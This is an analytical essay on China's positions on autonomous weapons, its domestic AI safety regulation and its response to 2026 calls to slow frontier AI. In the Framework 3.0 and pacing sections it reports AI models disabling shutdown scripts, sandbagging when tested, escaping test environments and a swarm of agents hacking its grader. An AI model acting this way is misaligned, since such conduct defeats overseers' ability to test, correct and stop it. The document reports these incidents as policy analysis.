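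The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons was fairly mild. It asked members of the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. China had told the UN that October that it supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, much like its promise to join nuclear disarmament talks when conditions are ripe. The Lieber Institute takes "mature" to mean that countries must first agree on definitions and on what the rules would cover, which lets Beijing decide when the conditions have been met.

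The November 2025 white paper treats military AI as one of several new fields that need international rules, along with outer space and cyberspace. It restates the main points of the 2021 paper but sets no limit on any Chinese weapon.

The vote on nuclear command is harder to reconcile with what Xi agreed in Lima a year earlier. Mexico proposed the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The text printed by the United Nations demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems". Four of the five recognised nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, Britain and France, voted against it. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, noted that China, the fifth, abstained along with India and Pakistan.

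The most likely reason China abstained is that the resolution covers not only the launch decision but also the steps leading up to it, for which China is upgrading its systems. The Seoul text also covers those steps, but the Lima statement does not.

### The review conference of November 2026

The Geneva talks made some progress in September 2026, when an expert group adopted a report by consensus after three years of work. At a meeting the following week, China's delegate favoured new rules for emerging military technologies and asked for a plan that everyone could accept, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, 2026).

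According to the next day's United Nations transcript, the expert group had agreed on a report that characterises autonomous weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, and requires human judgement and control to ensure that users obey those laws. It also lists ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable. France's delegate said the report confirmed the approach of banning some systems and regulating others. China has argued for a version of that approach since 2022, so China's general idea has won wide support, although its five conditions have not.

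Austria's delegate complained that a few countries, which he or she did not name, had insisted on deleting important paragraphs at the last minute. The American delegate called the report a significant accomplishment and asked for several more years, including time for countries to voluntarily share how they apply the law. Russia saw no need for new restrictions.

These differences reappeared at the review conference, which opened on 16 November. Russia delayed the start by objecting to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. The United States wanted five years to develop a non-binding text, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described China's position there as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

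Early on 21 November, the members agreed at UN talks to spend two years developing an agreement on autonomous weapons. The expert group will recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The conference president said some delegations refused to let the mandate include the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

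China attracted much less criticism. It may have been willing to accept more limits, or it may have been glad to let others object. It is hard to tell which, because under the consensus rule a single objection can block an agreement, so China would not have needed to object if another country did.

### Slowing a rival or keeping control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing strongly favours an AI arms control treaty for two reasons. They say it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and officials will enforce the rules in the United States while the Chinese Communist Party ignores them. They add that China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

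The evidence that China would cheat on a treaty is indirect. Dodge and Hochberg cite China's conduct under trade agreements and earlier violations of arms treaties by Germany and the Soviet Union. China's behaviour also does not fit their argument. A government that planned to cheat would want a broad, strict treaty with poor verification, because only its rivals would obey it. China has instead proposed a ban so narrow that it would probably not affect any known American weapon, and it has abstained on resolutions that went further.

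China's inferiority is better documented, by the Lancaster study among others. Li Song's appeal to the great powers for restraint was also clearly directed at Washington. But a country that is behind has conflicting interests in slowing the leader and avoiding limits on itself. In the weapons talks, China has given priority to avoiding limits. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an "irreversible trend", according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). A diplomat who hoped to stop the Americans would be unlikely to describe it that way.

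Dodge and Hochberg are more convincing when they say that AI is nearly impossible to inspect, because the same model can do legal work and help with a cyberattack on the same day. (They disclose that an AI model wrote most of this section of their essay.) The same difficulty applies to weapons, because a drone that needs human permission to attack and one that doesn't may differ only by a software setting. This is a good reason to doubt that a treaty would work, but it doesn't explain why China supports one.

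The other reading is that Chinese leaders fear an accidental war and the loss of political control over their own forces. In its 2022 working paper, China asks that military AI help prevent unintended escalation. China's five conditions also support this reading, since only one is mainly about protecting civilians and three describe a weapon that its own side cannot direct, stop or predict.

Such a weapon would be especially unwelcome in China, where the armed forces belong to the Party and political officers share command of units. Xi has also removed many senior generals, and in January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the highest-ranking officer under him. Xi's concern about loyalty makes him unlikely to deploy lethal machines that nobody can recall.

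But distrust of generals could also make AI more attractive. Software can help headquarters watch distant units and give them orders directly, and unlike generals, it does not form factions. Xi may want a lot of military AI as long as the Party's top leaders control it, and China's definition of an acceptable weapon would permit roughly that.

This second reading explains China's diplomacy less well than it explains what China is unlikely to build. Beijing can forbid its own army to use uncontrollable weapons without signing anything. It needs agreements only to restrain other countries or manage crises with them. It has been hesitant to make such agreements, and it declined to endorse the Seoul text and abstained in a vote on nuclear command. In 2022 it also cut off military channels meant to prevent accidents.

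The record shows most clearly that China's government wants to keep supervised autonomous weapons while it catches up, and also wants credit for supporting a treaty. Fear of containment does not explain this position well. Austria and Mexico were not trying to hold China back when they campaigned for rules on these weapons, and American opposition should have made the proposals more attractive to a government that suspected Washington of using such limits to contain it.

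China has faced little pressure so far to defend this position, because the United States and Russia have objected first. The pressure could grow before the expert group finishes in 2028, particularly if Washington builds on the understanding about human involvement in military decisions that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen during the week of the review conference. Chinese delegates would then have to say whether they would accept binding rules for drones that choose their own targets but can still be recalled.

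## China's own AI safety rules and its proposed world organisation

Chinese regulators decide which chatbots companies may offer to the public, and they can examine how the underlying models were trained. No foreign government asked for these limits, so they show what Beijing will impose when it has no reason to suspect a foreign motive. The limits are strict on political content and on some products for children. But Chinese officials have so far issued mainly advice on the dangers that most worry frontier researchers, such as a model deceiving its testers.

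### Rules for public AI services

The central rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven Chinese agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt.

If a service could sway public opinion or "mobilise" society, which in practice covers most chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment before launch and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Filing works much like licensing, because officials can turn a company down and the service cannot lawfully launch without the filing.

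In February 2024 a standards body, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), published a standard for the assessment. Under it, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. The chatbot should refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss every sensitive subject. The 31 risks also include discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and unreliable medical answers, but not a model escaping human control.

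The rules also cover training. Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded the newsletter Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that providers are responsible for the data they use in pre-training and for the labels people add to it. Regulators may inspect the data, the labels and the algorithms. After launch, a provider must police content, protect users and label AI-generated material.

In 2026 officials added to these rules a regulation on AI companions, which bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. They softened several other requirements before finalising it, but the ban still stops companies from selling virtual partners to some teenagers who would have paid for them.

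In May the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over decisions. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, said would be the first in the world.

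### What Framework 3.0 asks for

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) gives much more attention to the dangers of frontier AI than earlier editions did. TC260 wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration and released it on 14 September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. It is the third edition in three years.

In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which models help to improve themselves and progress speeds up. It thinks people may lose the ability to predict or control where this leads. It calls for vigilance but sets no level of self-improvement at which a developer should stop.

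TC260 is more specific about deception. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others detected that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. TC260 does not name the models. It concludes that such behaviour could make safety tests unreliable and let AI avoid human intervention.

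Zhao says developers should check a model's safety during training as well as afterwards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Li's account appears in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by 央广网, the website of China National Radio. The South Korean news site OhmyNews compares the framework's long appendix on agents to a personnel system. Each agent should get its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person should approve its high-risk actions, and its operator should cancel its credentials when retiring it.

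The framework is not mandatory, but regulators can use it as "a yardstick" to judge companies, Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told state television, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Voluntary guidance in China can quickly become a requirement in practice this way. TC260's 2024 standard for chatbots was also formally voluntary, but companies had to meet it to get through filing.

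Regulators may not yet be able to measure much against this standard. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration, told the same China National Radio report that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Wang's remark is probably candid, because officials promoting a new policy rarely volunteer such weaknesses.

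TC260 also lists American policy as a safety risk, though it does not name the United States. Its list of dangers "inherent" in AI includes "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. According to OhmyNews, another appendix's definition of trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and the right not to be forced to take sides.

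A sudden loss of chips or software could disrupt a hospital or power company that relied on AI, but that is a different kind of problem from a model that ignores a shutdown command. Putting both in one document is diplomatically useful to China, because a delegation that brings up export controls in talks on AI safety, as one did at Geneva in 2024, can now say that they are part of the subject.

### Where the rules run out

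The 2023 measures apply only to those providing a service to the public, regardless of how capable the model is. The table shows how they apply in some common cases.

| Case | Do the 2023 measures apply? |
|---|---|
| A company opens a chatbot to the public in mainland China | Yes |
| A developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download | Unclear, since this may not count as a service |
| Another company builds a public chatbot on those weights | Yes, and that company is responsible |
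| A developer's own staff use a model that it has not released | No |
| A Chinese company offers a chatbot only to customers abroad | No |

Open weights are the most obvious gap, because China's leading labs release so many of their models this way. TC260 acknowledges that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. But it also criticises closed models because they are hard for outsiders to audit. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* quotes Xi telling the world to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

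Beijing may still treat the most capable open models differently. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government could introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理), with controls that vary by risk. The export limits that two ministries proposed in October do not go that far, and Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* judged that they did not mean the end of open weights. Some labs have meanwhile become more careful voluntarily. The same newsletter reports that Zhipu released its GLM-5.3 model in stages and that Moonshot has curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks.

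The exemption for internal use may be the bigger gap. A model that improves itself would probably do so inside a lab, by writing code or running experiments for its successor, long before customers saw the result. The developer would not have to file anything until it launched a service. Regulators could then examine the training, but the system they were worried about would already exist.

Chinese law also does not require labs to give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside the lab while they train a model. American law doesn't either, though Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed this for American labs. Testing in China relies on the companies themselves and on state-backed bodies, above all the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry.

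In July 2025 CAICT published tests of 15 models from three companies. Its tests have found serious safety problems, but it has anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Foreign governments and Chinese customers usually don't know which company is responsible for a dangerous model, though a regulator may.

### How much safety work Chinese developers do

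Concordia AI publishes the most detailed regular survey of Chinese safety work, and released its 2026 edition on 14 July. It found that the number of frontier AI safety papers published in China each month rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the previous year. Both figures come from Catherine Thorbecke's Bloomberg column in The Korea Times, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*.

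For its 2024 edition, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, and sorted them by research topic. It counted only research on frontier models, mainly large ones, and left out safety-relevant work on smaller models. If Concordia used a similar method in 2026, its figure is a fairly good measure of interest in frontier safety. A 60% rise over ten months is about 5% a month. But Chinese researchers are also writing more AI papers of every kind, so safety's share of their work may have grown much less.

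The figure for developers is more worrying because the test was easy to pass. A company that released six models and reported results for only one would have counted among the five. Concordia promotes international cooperation on AI safety and has some reason to make Chinese efforts look promising. This makes its unflattering finding more believable.

China's record is unusually bad in some comparisons, but not in all. The American non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, to xAI in the United States and to Mistral in France. Mistral came last, despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws.

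Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that Chinese labs generally treat safety more as a matter of complying with rules than as research worth doing for its own sake. Several people there blamed American chip controls for leaving labs with too little computing power for testing. Labs short of chips do have to choose how to use them, but the controls don't stop a company from publishing the results it already has.

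### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Vaid (2026) reported in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* that Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time on 17 July 2026. In his speech, he said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others", according to Thorbecke.

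The first of these statements is more specific than the April 2025 Politburo readout. It extends the idea of human control, which Xi had accepted in Lima for nuclear weapons, to AI in general. He did not explain what human control would require of a company or who would check compliance.

The second part is China's usual complaint about American chip controls. By including it in the same speech, Xi made clear that he would not accept safety as a reason to hold back Chinese technology. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs adds that Xi presented China as a responsible country that keeps improving its own AI laws and ethical rules. That claim is better supported than it was a few years ago, but Xi was speaking to foreign guests he wanted to join a new organisation.

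### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a world AI organisation at the same conference in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found the details and timetable vague at the time. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN secretary-general António Guterres attended, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

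The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). China's main stated aim is to help developing countries close an "intelligence gap" with richer ones. TC260 also names WAICO in Framework 3.0 as a place for countries to align their rules and technical standards.

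The 29 original members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and nine other African countries, according to Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). The 36 countries do not include any European Union member, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. China is the only one of the 36 whose companies build models close to the frontier.

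By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and the standing committee of China's legislature had ratified the agreement. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was taking the lead in ratifying it and would work to get the organisation running, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026). Guo said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on building AI skills in poorer countries. He did not mention inspecting labs or limiting models, and an organisation without the United States could do little about American labs or models.

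WAICO is still useful to Beijing. Countries that adopt Chinese technical standards will find it easier to buy Chinese AI, and their votes may help China when the UN writes global rules. Many members are drawn to it because few American companies or officials are offering them much help with AI.

### Real concern, or control and influence?

If Chinese officials are really concerned about frontier AI, they should pay attention to dangers that do not threaten the Party's control of information and be willing to impose some burden on companies. Their recent behaviour partly fits these expectations. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, warned about frontier models escaping their test environments and attacking real systems, according to Outlook India. The policy on agents and the planned mandatory standard address the same danger, and neither has much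 to do with censorship.

Official views have also changed quickly. In November 2025 CAICT ranked loss of control as only a medium-to-low priority for regulators, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Three months later it added deception and loss of control to its standard safety tests, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. In May a specialist interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought the Chinese government had moved AI safety much higher on its agenda but was still undecided. The explanation that Chinese leaders doubt AI poses extreme risks was fairly strong in 2024 but is weaker now.

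Some Chinese specialists think these worries could support an agreement. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Americans, describes similar fears on both sides about loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). Xiao recommends that the two countries set up ways to communicate about major AI incidents and jointly discuss how to test models. The essay is better evidence of what Chinese experts think than of what officials would sign.

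The case that China's AI rules serve political control rests on which rules are compulsory. Regulators can stop a company from launching a chatbot that criticises the Party, while a company that ignores TC260's advice on deceptive models may face no penalty. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese authorities still focus mainly on information security and content, and less on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Both *Framework 3.0* and WAICO also serve China's image abroad. The day after TC260 released the framework, Guo cited it when journalists asked about warnings from American AI researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

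But a party that insists on supervising what chatbots say also has good reason to fear AI agents that disobey their operators. Content rules are older and much easier to write than rules against uncontrollable AI. Officials have lists of forbidden subjects from decades of censorship, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is hiding its abilities.

The concern is probably real, but Chinese officials seem to rank it below political control and economic growth. TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". So far Beijing has limited how companies offer AI to the public and how agents behave, but not how capable a model may become or how much compute a lab may use to train one. Reporting accidents, sharing testing methods and requiring safeguards on agents fit its existing policies, so it would find these easier to agree to than a ceiling on training, which would be new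 to Chinese law.

Even modest agreements still depend partly on who sponsors them. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another American attempt to contain China's technology, according to Thorbecke. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts also ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on AI safety when it has no basic federal law on AI. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that goodwill would change much and rates China's willingness "to make and abide by" firm international commitments as low.

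Beijing could enforce an agreement on its own companies. Its regulators already have the power to examine training data and algorithms, and could extend these checks to unreleased models without building a new system. But foreign governments would have to trust the regulators' reports or ask to see the evidence themselves, and China's current rules don't give them access to it.

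## The calls of 2026 to slow frontier AI

In 2026 the heads of several American AI companies asked for frontier AI development to be deliberately slowed so that safeguards could keep up, an idea they call pacing. Chinese law has never limited how fast frontier AI advances. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a public letter on pacing appeared in late July. The best-known plan followed in September. Chinese officials and state media attacked that plan, which would also have kept China behind.

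### What Amodei proposed

On 12 September Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

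Pacing in this sense means that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

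The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the proposal the same weekend.

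American companies would therefore slow down first, and Chinese labs would not have to act until the third step. Amodei told CBS that the long-term aim with China was "a speed limit on the rate of AI progress", but that this would probably be very hard to get, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

### Why the plan would keep China behind

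Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because Chinese projects will pass them if they slow down more. A bigger lead gives them more time for safety work, so he wants it to be "as large as possible". Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that he asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and warned that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger". He also wanted stronger protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

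This reasoning is consistent, at least if one thinks Chinese companies will not slow down voluntarily, but it makes the third step harder. Chinese leaders would be asked to cooperate with people who had just argued for weakening their AI industry and who would gain more time from every new restriction on it. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese specialist on relations with the United States, has said more generally that the line between safety and advantage is becoming blurred.

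Amodei kept this part of the plan after the Chinese criticism. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), described the third step as international coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". It also proposed American legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### How Beijing replied

On 14 September a journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's warning of a Chinese lead. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He added that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI development. Guo took no position on embedded evaluators, speed limits or any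 other mechanism. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the answer was a response to the framing.

State media were much blunter and did use the word "containment". The Global Times called the essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Its editorial also said that shutting China out of global AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of AI, as Chen reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. The newspaper thus accepted that the danger exists but accused Amodei of exploiting it.

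An editorial in China Daily, another state newspaper, called the American executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and compared their plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it also said the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and welcomed the planned talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

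Chinese commentators also suspected a commercial motive. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into "lasting institutional barriers". Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates*, which quotes Zhang, points out that the essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion by selling shares. Zhang said the call for a slowdown suited that timing, because talk of responsibility could excuse any slower revenue growth. The timing is awkward for Anthropic, but Zhao doubts that financial pressure explains calls for pacing. Such pressure can work in either direction, since a company that needs investors has a reason to release products faster, while one that can't pay for enough computing may have to postpone training.

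Almost any American policy on AI would count as containment by the reasoning of some commentary in state media. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American technology companies wanted a slowdown to stop rivals from closing the gap, while American officials opposed a moratorium to preserve US hegemony. The experts in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* concluded that both positions aim to contain China.

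On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a widely read blog post that Anthropic's permanent control of the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Liu also said that slacking off would achieve nothing, because other companies' models would develop anyway. American executives give the same reason for not slowing down alone. Online reaction to Liu's post in China was overwhelmingly supportive, according to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reported that senior executives at Chinese AI companies have generally not called for slower development either.

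### Had China already refused?

David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI czar, told Fox News that China had "already rejected" slowing the development of the most advanced AI. The Associated Press report does not include his evidence. The public record supports the narrower claim that Beijing disliked this plan. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because it regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty.

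The United States had also made no offer for China to reject. Amodei runs a company and cannot negotiate for the United States, and the American government opposed his idea. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and called the fear of AI taking over a hoax. Chinese officials had no reason to give a considered answer on pacing while the US president was dismissing the idea.

Meanwhile, Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote that substantive talks could take place only after the United States showed that its safety rules were equally effective for its own companies. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence forum in Beijing that the two countries should build up a dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. The following weekend, Chinese officials agreed to open a dialogue.

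These statements do not show that Beijing would accept a slowdown. A government that wanted one could have welcomed the general idea and objected only to the chip controls, as Chinese diplomats often do with disarmament proposals. Guo did not do that, and neither did China's head of state security, Chen Yixin, in an article on the dangers of AI published the day before Guo spoke. Chen named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as a threat to China's critical infrastructure and called for a system to manage AI security risks, but in the reported passages he did not ask anyone to slow down.

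The explanation that Chinese officials doubt extreme risks is hard to apply here. Framework 3.0, which TC260 released on the day Guo spoke, warned of recursive self-improvement, one of Amodei's two reasons for pacing. The containment and catch-up explanations still fit, since the plan came from Americans and would have kept China behind. Telling them apart would require knowing how Beijing would respond to limits that affected China's gap with the United States in different ways.

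### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers and is not a forecast. Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader and both advance at the same rate of *r* units of capability per month. The gap between them is then 6*r* units. The table shows the gap a year later under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
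| No limits | *r* | *r* | 6*r* |
| Both halve their pace | *r*/2 | *r*/2 | 6*r* |
| Both stop at the level the leader has reached | 0 | *r* until it gets there | None, since it closes in six months |
| Only the leader halves its pace | *r*/2 | *r* | None, since it closes in 12 months |
| The leader halves its pace and chip limits cut the follower's to a quarter | *r*/2 | *r*/4 | 9*r* |
| Chip limits alone | *r* | *r*/4 | 15*r* |

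In the fifth case, the leader gains a quarter of *r* on the follower each month, which adds 3*r* over the year.

Four of these arrangements could be called a slowdown, but they leave the follower anywhere from level with the leader to 50% further behind than it is now. An equal cut in pace looks fair and keeps the capability gap the same, but the follower then needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's present level. A ceiling at that level restrains only the leader at first. So the design of a limit should matter more to Beijing than whether Americans call it a slowdown.

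The fifth case is the closest to Amodei's plan, and Chinese officials would understandably dislike it. But the last case is a fairer comparison for China's choice, because the United States restricts chips whether or not its companies slow down. Under those limits, an American slowdown cuts the gap after a year from 15*r* to 9*r*. Chinese leaders who cared only about the gap should therefore welcome the slowdown, even while they opposed the chip limits.

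Chinese state media condemned both halves. One likely reason is disbelief that companies would slow down. Ma said that none actually would and that each wanted the others to do so. Another likely reason is that a safety argument could prolong the chip controls by giving other governments a reason to support them. Zhang's complaint about lasting barriers fits this reason.

The illustration leaves out two things that could change the results. If AI speeds up its own development, the leader's pace will rise with its capability, and the gap will grow even without chip limits. A follower would then gain more from slowing the leader early. Chinese labs also learn a great deal from American models, so the follower's pace depends partly on the leader's. Suppose half of the follower's progress comes from this learning and shrinks in proportion when the leader slows. If the leader alone halves its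 pace, the follower's falls to three-quarters of *r*, and the gap takes two years to close instead of one.

### How far behind China is

Six months is a reasonable figure for the illustration, but estimates vary with what researchers measure. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. He used general benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Both estimates can be right, because a model may do better on general tests than at finding and exploiting software flaws.

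Over a longer period, Epoch has found that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Epoch dates models from their public release, which probably understates the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's contributor would add about two months to the estimate to account for this.

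The lag would probably be longer if Chinese labs had to work alone. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on past trends, that advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, and the institute thinks distillation lets Chinese labs close about half of it. ChinaTalk's contributor suspects that Chinese labs gain somewhat more than this by following American ones, since they can also reuse proven methods and buy training data after its price has fallen.

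American labs are trying to make it harder for others to follow them. They now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data collected by distillers by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning helps less with programming, because a customer can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million exchanges with its models in a campaign aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

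If Chinese labs depend this much on American ones, an American slowdown would partly slow China too. ChinaTalk's contributor concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies. If so, Beijing would also have less to bargain with, since Washington would not have to make concessions for Chinese restraint it was already getting.

China's small lag in AI serves as an argument against regulation in Washington and as proof of success in Beijing. Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". The Global Times cited a Stanford report that put the performance gap between top models at 2.7%, and used the figure to explain why Americans were anxious.

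### Would any lead feel large enough?

Qian, the GovAI researcher, argues that no lead would feel large enough to Washington. On a trip there, Qian repeatedly heard that tighter chip controls would make people more comfortable with pacing by putting the United States further ahead. When Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Judging by American policy, Qian thinks the implicit answer is the further the better.

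Qian attributes this to what she calls the "but China" bundle, a set of beliefs about Chinese advantages that people hold regardless of what the benchmarks show. One is that talent is flowing back to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Another is that China will win because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, however, and no amount of power can replace missing chips. A third is that China has more data, although Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and labs in both countries start from much the same material.

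Qian's evidence about Washington is mainly conversations and the direction of policy, so it cannot rule out that some lead would satisfy someone. Amodei does set a limit in principle, since he would let American companies slow down by up to the size of their lead. But he doesn't say how large a lead would be enough, and as long as he wants it to be as large as possible, no lead would be large enough for him to relax the controls. Trump and Sacks haven't said at what point they would relax them either.

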